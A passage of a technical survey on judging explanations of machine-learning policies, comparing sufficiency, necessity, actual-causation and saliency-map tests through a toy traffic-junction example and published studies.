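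The fill value also matters here. Replacing inputs with ones instead of zeros leaves the test state unchanged, so no mask is comprehensive. The same problem occurs with zeros in three of the four states where the vehicle stops, because replacing inputs with zeros cannot make it go. An overseer who asked what the policy relied on in those three states would find that every mask scored zero.

The two scores can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. At the junction, b alone does better than a alone on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and "infidelity". Infidelity compares the changes in output that an explanation predicts with the changes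 that occur. They argue that requiring faithfulness in general doesn't settle which criterion to use, so whoever picks one has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. That seems right for overseers too. An overseer who wants to know whether a red light would have stopped the vehicle is asking about necessity and doesn't need a list of everything the policy read.

### Changing one input

But-for necessity asks that question directly. Input i is but-for necessary to the choice f(x) if there is some other value v for which

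f(x with input i set to v) ≠ f(x).

In the test state, only a passes. If the left light were red and everything else stayed the same, the vehicle would stop. Changing b alone has no effect because the policy doesn't read it, and changing the sign alone has no effect because the right-hand light is green too.

The list "a" is incomplete, but it contains no mistake. A policy that works step by step, as this one does, can't respond to a change in an input it never reads. Any input that passes the but-for test must therefore be one the policy read. Comprehensiveness guarantees less, because if removing a whole set changes the choice, at least one member made a difference, but the others may have made none, like b in the pair a and b.

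Failing the but-for test shows much less than passing it. The light that the policy obeys passes in all eight states of the junction, but the sign passes only in the four states where the lights differ. When the lights agree, the sign could point either way without changing the choice. An overseer who checked only junctions with matching lights might conclude that the vehicle doesn't read signs.

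Redundancy can also leave the list empty. For example, an emergency brake might fire if either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle. When both report one, neither report is but-for necessary, so the test identifies no reason for the braking. Engineers build such backups into safety equipment, so the test may be least informative where an overseer most needs it. A similar problem arises with photographs, because changing a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's choice. Changing many pixels at once can avoid this, but the set may again include pixels that had no effect on the choice.

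### How often a change would flip the choice

But-for necessity gives a yes or no for one state. A graded version asks how often an input is necessary. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity for a possible cause x and an outcome y as

PN = P(y would not have happened without x, given that x and y both happened).

Courts need a similar probability when they ask whether a chemical caused a particular person's illness: the probability that the person would have stayed well without exposure. Tian and Pearl show that records of who was exposed and who fell ill can't determine it without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person unexposed. The overseer of a policy, however, can run it again with the input changed.

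Suppose all eight states of the junction are equally common. In three of them, the left light is green and the vehicle goes. Turning that light red would have stopped it in two of those three, so PN for a green left light is 2/3. By symmetry, PN is also 2/3 for a green right light, and it is 1/2 for a sign that says "left". These figures describe the policy's overall behavior, but they give a and b the same score, so they can't show which light mattered in the test state. Restricting the calculation to the test state reduces it to the but-for test, which gives 1 for a and 0 for the others.

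Other researchers use "necessity" for different quantities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the share of cases with a given outcome in which the factor was present. By that definition, a dashboard lamp that is always lit is fully necessary for going even if the policy has no access to it, whereas Tian and Pearl's definition gives such a lamp a score of zero. The paper compares its measure to recall, the share of relevant cases that a search finds. An overseer can use the measure to see how much of the policy's behaviour a factor covers, without working out what the policy would have done if the factor had been different.

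In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) stay closer to the "what if" question. For a perfect hate-speech classifier reading "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not sufficient, since merely mentioning women isn't hateful. They replace sets of words that include "women" with text from a language model trained on neutral sentences, and record how often the classifier changes its answer. A classifier is likely to flag harmless mentions of a group if words for that group have high sufficiency, and to flag abuse aimed at objects such as cauliflower if those words have low necessity.

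Changing several words at once saves computation but spreads the credit among them. Balkır and colleagues weight a change to k words in proportion to 1/k. Flipping every combination of inputs in the test state once and weighting the results this way gives 0.79 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.36 for the sign. Although the policy read the sign and never read the light b, b scores higher, partly because it shares the credit whenever a and b change together.

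Necessity tests can still reveal faults in explanations that would pass a reproduction test. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues took 200 cases from each of three data sets on income and credit and tried to flip a model's decision by changing only one highly ranked input. The rankings came from LIME and from SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the others. On German credit data, changing any one of the top three inputs flipped the decision in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing inputs outside the top three nearly always flipped it. That comparison favors the lower-ranked inputs, because 17 of the 20 inputs could change together. Still, the results show that these methods can rank an input as most important even when changing it alone would not change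 the decision.

### Scores that depend on how a model combines its inputs

Redundancy also distorts comparisons between models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) calculate the highest possible comprehensiveness, the average fall in output as inputs are removed one at a time, for two small models with four inputs, all set to 1. One model adds 0.7 if either of its first two inputs is 1 and 0.3 if either of the last two is. Removing the first input does nothing because the second is still 1. The best removal order gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.6, so no explanation of this model can score higher, however accurate it is. The other model needs both inputs of each pair, so removing the first input lowers the output by 0.7, and the best average is 0.925.

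Real language models vary as much. On the same data set, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. They rescale each score between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could achieve on that model and input. Rescaling changed which models ranked as most faithful and makes the comparison fairer, but a redundant input still looks unimportant until its backup is also removed.

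Carton and colleagues test for redundancy by dropping words from a rationale at random, a few more each time, and tracking its sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the words duplicate one another, sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, because each dropped word returns to the rest of the text, where it can still support the answer. If the words work only in combination, sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. Rationales for film reviews, sentiment and personal attacks were largely redundant, while those for tasks that compare two texts mostly depended on several words together. An overseer who sees the redundant pattern should not take low comprehensiveness as a sign that the policy ignored the marked words.

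### Two lists that determine each other

In their strict logical forms, sufficiency and necessity can each be calculated from the other. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) consider two lists for a single choice. The first contains the minimal sufficient reasons, which guarantee the choice whatever the other inputs are. The second contains what they call contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of inputs that can flip the choice if they change and everything else stays the same.

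For the test state, the minimal sufficient reasons are the pair a and c and the pair a and b. The minimal changes are to a alone, and to b and c together. Turning the right-hand light red and pointing the sign at it stops the vehicle, though neither change does so alone. Each set in one list shares at least one input with every set in the other. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds, and that each list consists of exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every set in the other (its minimal hitting sets).

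If a set of kept inputs includes none of the inputs altered by some flipping change, that change is still possible with the kept inputs fixed, so they don't guarantee the choice. Conversely, if the kept inputs don't guarantee the choice, some change among the other inputs flips it, and the set includes none of the inputs altered by that change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this result to earlier work by Reiter on diagnosing faulty systems.

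According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), some researchers call the flipping sets "necessary reasons". In that usage, b and c together are a necessary reason at the junction, although neither is but-for necessary on its own. According to the same paper, Dabkowski and Gal described both kinds of mask for photographs in 2017, as the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region.

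*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that this link often gives a quicker way to find a smallest sufficient reason than searching for one directly. The method first finds flipping changes, then finds a smallest set that includes at least one input from each. The second step is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often handle it in practice. The link also means that an input belongs to *every* minimal sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can flip the choice. At the junction this is true only of a, so on both views the left light mattered, and neither settles the roles of b and c.

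More tests of this kind can't settle them, because both lists depend entirely on which inputs lead to which choices. A second program for the same junction could look at both lights first, follow them if they agree, and read the sign only if they differ. It would make the same choice as the two-light policy in all eight states, so every test so far would give the same result for both. Yet in the test state the second program reads only a and b. That pair is therefore a correct account of the second program, although it is a wrong account of the two-light policy. An overseer could tell which of the two is driving only from evidence about the steps inside the program.

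## The view that explanation means actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation face a similar difficulty when one event causes a result that a backup would otherwise have caused. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, but people still call her throw the cause rather than his.

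Some researchers hold that an explanation should name the *actual causes* of a choice, meaning whatever brought about that particular choice on that run. This requires a definition of "brought about" that still works when a backup would have produced the same result. In the test state, the sign at the junction is in Suzy's position. It sent the vehicle to a green light, but the vehicle would also have found a green light if the sign had pointed the other way.

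### Halpern's definition

The definition starts from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables, called exogenous, take their values from outside the model, and a setting of all of them is called a context. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of other variables, so the context determines the value of every variable. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

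In the simplest model, which has one equation, the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. Nothing in this model distinguishes the two throws, so no definition could pick out Suzy's as the cause. Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published the first version of the definition in 2001, therefore add two variables for what happens between the throws and the shattering. "Suzy's rock hits" is true if she throws. "Billy's rock hits" is true if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

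In the 2015 version, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an event φ in a context if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X had the values x, and φ happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had taken the values x′ while W kept the values it actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

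AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, as Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. When W isn't empty, we can hold part of what actually happened fixed while changing something else. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it.

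Earlier versions also let W take values it never had, for instance by supposing that Billy had not thrown, and then needed a further condition to keep Billy from counting as a cause. Halpern admits that one can show such a definition to be useful but cannot prove it right.

### The junction in three causal models

With only the inputs and the choice as variables, the two-light policy has one equation:

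choice = (a and c) or (b and not c).

In a model this simple, the causes of "go" in the test state are the minimal changes found earlier that flip the output. The variable a is a cause by itself, and b and c form a joint cause. The sign and the right light have the same causal status, even though the policy read the sign and not the right light.

Is b responsible for the choice, or is only the pair responsible? *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) rejects both answers for joint causes in general, because holding only the set responsible means that no single feature is, and holding every member equally responsible means that the context makes no difference. In the paper's example, Alice is turned down and her credit transmits no influence to that decision, so her gender alone is responsible. By that standard, b should not count as responsible,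 because no influence passed from the right light to the choice.

To get that result at the junction, the model needs the policy's inner steps. Add a variable L for "the left light says go" and a variable R for "the right light says go":

L = a and c,
R = b and not c,
choice = L or R.

In the test state, L is 1 and R is 0. If the sign is changed to point right while R is held at 0, its actual value, L falls to 0 and the vehicle stops, so the sign is a cause by itself. The pair b and c therefore fails AC3, because c is a cause without b. Changing b leaves L at 1 no matter what else is held fixed, so b is not part of any cause. This leaves a and c, the inputs the policy read.

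The second program looks at both lights first and reads the sign only if they differ, so its inner steps are different. Let P be "both lights are green" and Q be "the lights differ and the one the sign names is green". The vehicle goes if P or Q is 1. In the test state, P is 1 and Q is 0. Turning the right light red while holding Q at 0 stops the vehicle, so b is a cause. Changing the sign leaves P at 1, so the vehicle still goes and c is not a cause.

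The table also gives each input's degree of responsibility, which measures how directly the choice depended on that input. The degree is 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the smallest cause containing the input and W is the smallest set for which AC2 holds. An input that belongs to no cause has degree 0.

| Input | Inputs and choice only | Two-light policy with L and R | Second program with P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
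| a | cause, 1 | cause, 1 | cause, 1 |
| b | part of a joint cause, ½ | not a cause, 0 | cause, ½ |
| c | part of a joint cause, ½ | cause, ½ | not a cause, 0 |

The definition of actual causation can distinguish two programs that make the same choice on every input, which no test of sufficiency or necessity on the inputs could do. But it relies entirely on the equations for the programs' inner steps to do this, and someone has to supply those equations. An explainer trained to imitate the policy can't supply them, because it learns from inputs and choices, which are the same for both programs. Starting from the policy's internal features, as SSINet's decoder does, doesn't solve this as long as the loss compares only actions.

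### From causes to explanations

A cause concerns one context. An explanation is for somebody who may not know which context they are in, so Halpern defines it separately. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out the definition in two stages. X = x is a *sufficient cause* of φ if

- **SC1.** X had the values x, and φ happened;
- **SC2.** at least one member of X belongs to an actual cause of φ, perhaps together with variables outside X;
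- **SC3.** setting X to x brings about φ in every context;
- **SC4.** no smaller part of X meets the other conditions.

An *explanation* relative to a set K of contexts must meet the same requirements across K, and X = x and φ must both hold in at least one context in K. K can be the set of situations that the person asking considers possible.

At the junction, with all eight states in K, "go" in the test state has two explanations among the inputs: a with c, and a with b. Adding L and R to the model doesn't remove the second pair, because two green lights still guarantee "go" and SC2 requires only that one member belong to a cause, as a does. Adding these inner steps therefore corrects the list of causes but not the list of explanations. An overseer who wants to know what the policy read should ask for causes. K is still useful because it can reflect what the overseer already knows. If the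 overseer knows that the sign says "left", K shrinks to four states and the left light alone is the explanation.

These conditions are too strict for photographs, so Chockler and Halpern grade them with two probabilities. The first, α, is how often SC2 holds among the contexts where X = x and φ both occur. The second, β, is how often setting X to x produces φ.

Chockler and Halpern use the grades to explain an absence, such as a classifier's answer "no tumour". Tumours are so rare that almost any healthy-looking pixel would seem to explain the answer. They propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be close to 1, so that an explanation has to cover all the likely sites. They add that no existing tool could explain an absence, because the tools rank pixels and no pixel matters more than another when a tumour could be anywhere.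 A driving policy that stops because it detects no cue to go presents the same problem, and the zero-filled masks for the stopped vehicle were blank.

### Applying the theory to photographs

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) implement the theory in a tool called ReX. Their causal model of a classifier has a variable for each pixel, set to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed fill value hides it. A single equation, computed by running the classifier, sets the output to 1 if the label is the same as for the full photograph and 0 otherwise. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) similarly treats the whole network as a single internal node with an unknown equation. Both models leave out everything between the pixels and the label.

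Within this model, a *single-context sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when the fill value replaces all the others. An explainer trained against a frozen policy with a fixed fill value is trained to find much the same set. The causal theory adds a new name and a proof, but explainers are already trained on the same test.

The proof shows that such a set is an actual cause, but of an event in the fully hidden photograph, which Chockler and colleagues assume the classifier labels differently. The event is that the original label is missing, and its cause is that these pixels are hidden. The causal claim therefore holds for the blank picture, not the original. At the junction, the blank input is (0, 0, 0) and the vehicle stops. Revealing b alone makes it go, so hiding b is a cause of that stop. This is because on a blank input the policy reads the sign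 as "right" and then looks at b, though it did neither in the test state.

ReX ranks pixels by *sufficient responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest single-context explanation that contains the pixel. With zeros as the fill, the test state has two such explanations, b alone and a with c. The right light, which the policy never read, therefore ranks first with a responsibility of 1, and the left light and the sign get ½ each.

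Computing exact responsibilities for a photograph would take far too long, so ReX approximates them. It cuts the picture into four random rectangles and tests every combination of hidden and visible ones. It then cuts up the rectangles that preserve the label and repeats the test on the pieces. It averages the scores over 20 rounds with different random starts, then reveals pixels in descending order of score until the label returns.

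Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers and four collections of photographs. They applied the last step, revealing pixels in order, to every tool's ranking and measured how much of the photograph had to be revealed. The table gives average percentages for ImageNet. Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer of the network, and RISE averages over random masks.

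| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |

ReX needs the least in every column, which is good evidence that it finds small sufficient sets, and it takes about six seconds per photograph. But smallness may not be a merit, since the smallest set in the junction example was the wrong one. Another test measures faithfulness more directly. Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto photographs in places where they didn't change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

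ReX does worse on deletion, which measures how quickly confidence falls as pixels disappear in ranked order. On ImageNet with ResNet50 it scored 0.34 and a version of SHAP scored 0.10, where lower is supposed to be better. Chockler and colleagues reply that a slow fall may only show that the photograph contains several explanations. Their photograph of a starfish has four separate regions that each suffice for the label, and its deletion score is 0.32. A photograph of a bison with one such region scores 0.10. They argue that a tool can score low on a photograph with several explanations only if its map has lost the information about all but the first. Once that region is gone, the remaining pixels disappear almost at random, which breaks up the other regions. The reply is plausible, since redundancy lowers comprehensiveness scores in the same way, but it also defends their own tool on a measure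 where it does worse.

### Several explanations, and complete ones

Many photographs have several sufficient regions. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX to search for explanations that don't overlap. Using ResNet50, they found more than one explanation for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, and for 48% when each explanation also had to reach 90% of the classifier's original confidence. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two of the explanations included part of the racket. A third showed only the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident on it than on either of the others. An overseer who saw only one of the first two would have had no reason to suspect that the shorts alone were enough to produce the label.

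They also prove that a picture of n pixels can have as many explanations as there are ways to choose half of its pixels. A picture of 20 pixels can therefore have 184,756 explanations, and a single mask from an explainer is one of them.

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call an explanation *complete* if it is not only sufficient, so that the classifier gives the same label when everything else is hidden, but also necessary, so that the label changes when only the explanation is hidden. It must also contain no smaller set that meets both conditions. At the junction, the complete explanation is the pair a and b, which has already turned out to be wrong for the two-light policy. A *1-complete* explanation must also reproduce the classifier's original confidence.

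Across three classifiers and three collections of photographs, keeping the label required about 4% of the image on average, while a 1-complete explanation required about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels produced the right label, but with a confidence of 0.04 instead of 0.60. Matching the original confidence required 82% of the picture, and some of the extra pixels lowered the confidence, which had risen to 0.76 along the way. The 53% average may overstate what the classifiers used, since ReX adds pixels greedily until the confidence agrees to four decimal places. Even so, a mask covering 4% of a photograph clearly leaves out much of what shaped the output.

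Kelly and Chockler also found that showing a classifier more of a photograph can undo a sufficient explanation. A few pixels were enough for ResNet50 to output the label "ladybug". With a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to a young newt, and with the whole photograph it was "ladybug" again. The sign has the same effect at the junction, where b alone gives "go" but b with the sign gives "stop". Requiring the label to stay the same under every partial masking would rule out both cases. At the junction, this would leave a with c and a with b, the two strict sufficient reasons again.

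Kelly and Chockler prove a result that explains this agreement. When a model has only independent inputs and an output, its actual causes are the minimal flipping sets, and its explanations across all contexts are the strict sufficient reasons. Changing some inputs leaves the others at their actual values, so the clause needed in Suzy's case, which holds them there, makes no difference. In such a model, the causal view reduces to the earlier views.

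### Which variables belong in the model

Researchers disagree about whether pixels are independent. Chockler and Halpern imagine two coupled pixels in which switching on the first turns off the second, much as Suzy's rock keeps Billy's from hitting the bottle, and they urge researchers to account for such links. In their paper on multiple explanations, Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels are independent, since covering a cat's ear in a photograph doesn't change its eye. Chockler and colleagues seem to be right about a policy that receives a finished picture. The links matter for questions about the scene, because removing a car from a road would also remove its shadow, while erasing the car from the picture would not.

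With other kinds of data, ignoring links between inputs distorts the results. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a network rates as high risk, scoring 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. One suspected cause is the applicant's negative cashflow. In the paper's model of the applicant's finances, removing the negative cashflow would also create an unsecured exposure, and the score would stay high. Removing it while holding the exposure at its actual value flips the rating, so negative cashflow is a cause.

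Strobel and colleagues then applied the method to a network that flags households in the United States food-assistance programme for review. A model based on the programme's regulations gave a median of 23 causes for each flagged household. Treating the inputs as independent gave a median of 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious according to the model. These figures depend on the model being right, which they assume. The model's equations describe how the inputs affect one another but treat the network as a single step. They help an overseer avoid comparisons with impossible cases, such as a household with low expenses and all the consequences of high ones, but they don't show how the network combined its inputs.

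Which steps inside a policy count as causes can depend on the variables chosen for the model. Halpern considers a forest fire after both a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. With no other variables, the lightning and the match form a joint cause. Adding a variable for "match without lightning" makes lightning the only cause. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. An overseer has more reason to be wary, since whoever builds the model could choose variables so that an embarrassing cause no longer counts as one.

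A policy has real inner steps that a model can describe correctly or incorrectly, but even a correct description may be too coarse. Suppose the model of the two-light policy replaced L and R with one inner variable, "the colour of the light that the policy read". The policy does compute this, but pointing the sign the other way leaves the colour green, and holding the variable at green only ensures that the vehicle goes. The sign is then no longer a cause by itself, and b and c are a joint cause again, so the model has to represent the two routes separately to recover what the policy read.

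A deeper objection comes from an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a railway switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. Both tracks are clear, and they rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The example has the same structure as the junction, with the switch as the sign and the clear tracks as green lights. Flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival if the variables record whether each track is blocked, but it is a cause if they record which track the train took. In the second case, if we hold "the train went left" at 0 and set the switch to left, the train never arrives.

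Halpern discounts this result because a train that doesn't go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened. The idea goes back to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008), which argues that equations alone can't determine what caused what and adds assumptions about what normally happens. By the same standard, the sign would not count as a cause of "go", because the argument that it is one requires the sign to say "right" and the right light to be green while R stays at 0.

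That would be a serious drawback, because it would also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause. Her throw counts as one only if Billy's perfectly aimed rock can miss with nothing in its way, which is no more normal. Normality is probably better suited to questions of blame than to this one. An overseer who wants to know which route carried the choice can reasonably block the other route and see what happens, even if the resulting state is odd.

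### The cost of more variables

To check a candidate cause, a program has to consider changing each variable, holding it at its actual value, or letting it follow its equation. With n variables that makes about 3ⁿ combinations, or 23 trillion for 28 variables. Strobel and colleagues check the combinations in groups. They compute a range for the network's output over each group, discard the group if no output in the range would change the prediction, and split it if the range is inconclusive. On artificial test problems with 28 variables, the method found every minimal cause in a median of 34.5 seconds. With 34 variables, no run finished within the three-minute limit.

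With ten variables in the causal model, run times barely changed as the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden units. That is possible only because the hidden units aren't variables in the model. If they were, the number of combinations would rise from 3¹⁰ towards 3⁸¹⁷⁰, and grouping them would probably not make the search feasible.

Theoretical results support the same conclusion. In Halpern's general setting, deciding whether even one variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. Chockler and colleagues prove that in their one-step model a program can quickly check whether a single pixel is a cause, though checking a larger set is still intractable in the worst case. The one-step assumption makes the causes of a photograph's label easier to compute, but it also removes the classifier's inner steps. Any practical model of those steps will have to group thousands of units into a few variables,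 and the merged colour variable shows how such grouping can go wrong.

### When causes among the inputs are enough

Many questions can be answered without knowing the network's inner steps. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) points out that one can compute actual causes and responsibility for a classifier while treating it as a black box. An outside auditor who can't look inside the network has no other option. If the auditor asks what would have stopped the vehicle, the minimal input changes that flip the output are a correct and complete answer, and they are the same for both programs.

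Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, take a similar approach to auditing medical classifiers. They take a scan that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar scan that it labels diseased. Then they move a small patch of pixels step by step towards values from the diseased scan's explanation until the label changes. They object to the usual approach of training a second network to generate the altered scan, because nobody can tell whether the result reflects the classifier or the generator.

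Their experiments support the objection. One of the generators they tested produced altered scans that closely resembled one another, so it may have learned a single change that fools the classifier. Their own method, using complete explanations, flipped the classifier's decision on 85% of 560 brain scans while staying within a fairly tight limit on visible change. On images of skin lesions, the generators succeeded more often once the limit was loose, but only by altering much of the picture. A trained explainer is also a second network, so its masks may likewise reflect its own learned patterns as well as the policy's.

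Knowing which inputs cause the output is no longer enough when the overseer needs to predict what happens outside the cases the model covers. The two programs at the junction agree in all eight states. But if the sensor for the right light fails and returns no reading, the two-light policy can still follow a "left" sign, while the second program can't complete its first step. Knowing which inputs the policy reads would tell the overseer which sensors the policy can do without.

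The developer of a policy can check this directly, because a neural network's internal values can be recorded. For the two-light policy, the developer would run the test state and note that R is 0, then point the sign to the right, hold R at 0, and run the policy again. If the vehicle stops, the sign was a cause. In a trained network no unit is labelled "the right light says go", so someone must first propose which units make up each route. A proposal that merges the routes would give the wrong causes, just as the single colour variable did.

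## The view that a mask is only a hypothesis to test on the policy

Developers can be wrong about which units form a route, and viewers can be wrong about what a mask means. One response is to treat the mask as a hypothesis. On this view, the mask explains nothing until somebody predicts how the policy would behave if the hypothesis were true, changes the policy's situation to test that prediction, and checks what the policy does.

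Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argued for this view in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using policies that play Atari games. They criticised claims based on saliency maps, pictures whose brighter pixels supposedly mattered more to the policy's choice. They tested maps made from gradients and by blurring or hiding parts of the frame, not maps made by trained explainers. But people interpret a trained explainer's mask in much the same way, so the argument applies to those masks too.

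### From a picture to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Every claim treated the bright regions as what the policy was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims (7%) came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments just collected more saliency maps. Some claims were too vague to be falsified. One was that the policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show otherwise. Saliency maps remain popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on them, compared with five on counterfactual states, which are altered situations in which the policy would act differently.

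To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form: what is salient, what the policy has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. One claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the policy has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball there.

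The wording matters because a mask by itself predicts nothing. In the test state at the junction, both lights are green, the sign indicates left and the vehicle goes. The table lists claims someone might base on three of the earlier masks, along with an edit that tests each claim.

| Mask keeps | Claim | Edit to the test state | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | It went because the right light was green | right light red | stop | go |
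| a, b | It goes only if both lights are green | right light red | stop | go |
| a, b | It goes whenever both lights are green | sign to the right | go | go |
| a, c | It obeys the light that the sign names | sign to the right, right light red | stop | stop |

The smallest mask to pass the sufficiency test with zeros as the fill keeps only b, but a single run refutes its obvious interpretation. The mask that keeps a and b supports one true claim and one false one, and an overseer can't tell from the mask which is true.

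### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring or blacking out pixels changes the picture but not the game. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion, and argue that testing claims about tunnels or enemies requires editing the game itself. A good edit changes the game while preserving the concept in question, for example by mirroring the whole scene. An edit is bad if it is "fat-handed", meaning it also changes something else that matters. To make precise edits, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object.

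In Breakout, they shifted the wall sideways, tunnel included, and expected the tunnel to stay about as bright. It grew dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still didn't match the original.

Atrey and colleagues next tested Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The policy may have been using the score to keep its place on a memorised route. To test this, they reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. The rewards changed by different amounts, usually because the player died early, but the brightness of the score followed almost the same course as before. The changes in brightness and reward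 were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27.

Enemies in Amidar also seemed to light up when they came near the player, which suggested that the policy was responding to the risk of collision. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed their brightness.

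The score test is the most informative of the three because it measured how well the policy played. The map correctly marked the score display as something the policy depended on, but it did not show how the policy used the display or how badly it would play without it. In the tunnel and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues compared maps with other maps. Those comparisons show that people had read too much into the original maps, but finding out whether the policy steers towards tunnels or avoids nearby enemies would take a test of its actions.

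### The reply from Shi and colleagues

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. Shi and colleagues, who trained the TSCI explainer to reproduce a policy's actions, call this conclusion "contentious". They object that Atrey and colleagues' method does not work for recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and that it evaluates maps by their agreement with human inspection, although the purpose of a map is to find what the model relies on.

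The objection about memory overstates a limit that Atrey and colleagues had already acknowledged. They wrote that *repeated* interventions would work badly on recurrent policies, which can memorise, but that other aspects of the approach would carry over. An overseer who can save the policy's memory along with the game state could make one edit, observe the result and restore both before making another.

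In the same paper, Shi and colleagues also intervened on the input of a policy that receives the last four frames together. They hid parts of selected frames and measured the policy's return. Hiding parts of any one of the three older frames did little harm, but hiding parts of the newest frame did more. When they hid parts of the newest three frames, or of all four, the policy's performance nearly collapsed. Their policy has a recurrent layer, so they evidently consider such tests informative about recurrent policies.

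The objection about human expectations is stronger. Suppose the Breakout policy had learned nothing about tunnels in general but a good deal about gaps on the right-hand side. A faithful map should then grow dimmer when the gap moves left, so the dimming would not be a fault in the map. But it would still refute the claim that the policy aims at tunnels, which people draw from the map and which Atrey and colleagues set out to test. They also acknowledge that a policy's concepts may differ from people's.

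It also doesn't apply to the score test, because a change in reward doesn't depend on which parts of the image anyone expected the policy to use. Shi and colleagues had themselves scored SSINet's masks against hand-marked road lines, which relies on human expectations at least as much.

### Later tests in altered games

Experiments since 2019 have given more reason to test what people infer from maps. In Pong, maps for one kind of policy highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the policy uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball, which works because the built-in opponent always follows the ball up and down. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes the policy play worse. The maps correctly mark the opponent's paddle, but they look like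 evidence of sensible play, and a viewer would hardly guess what the policy uses the paddle for.

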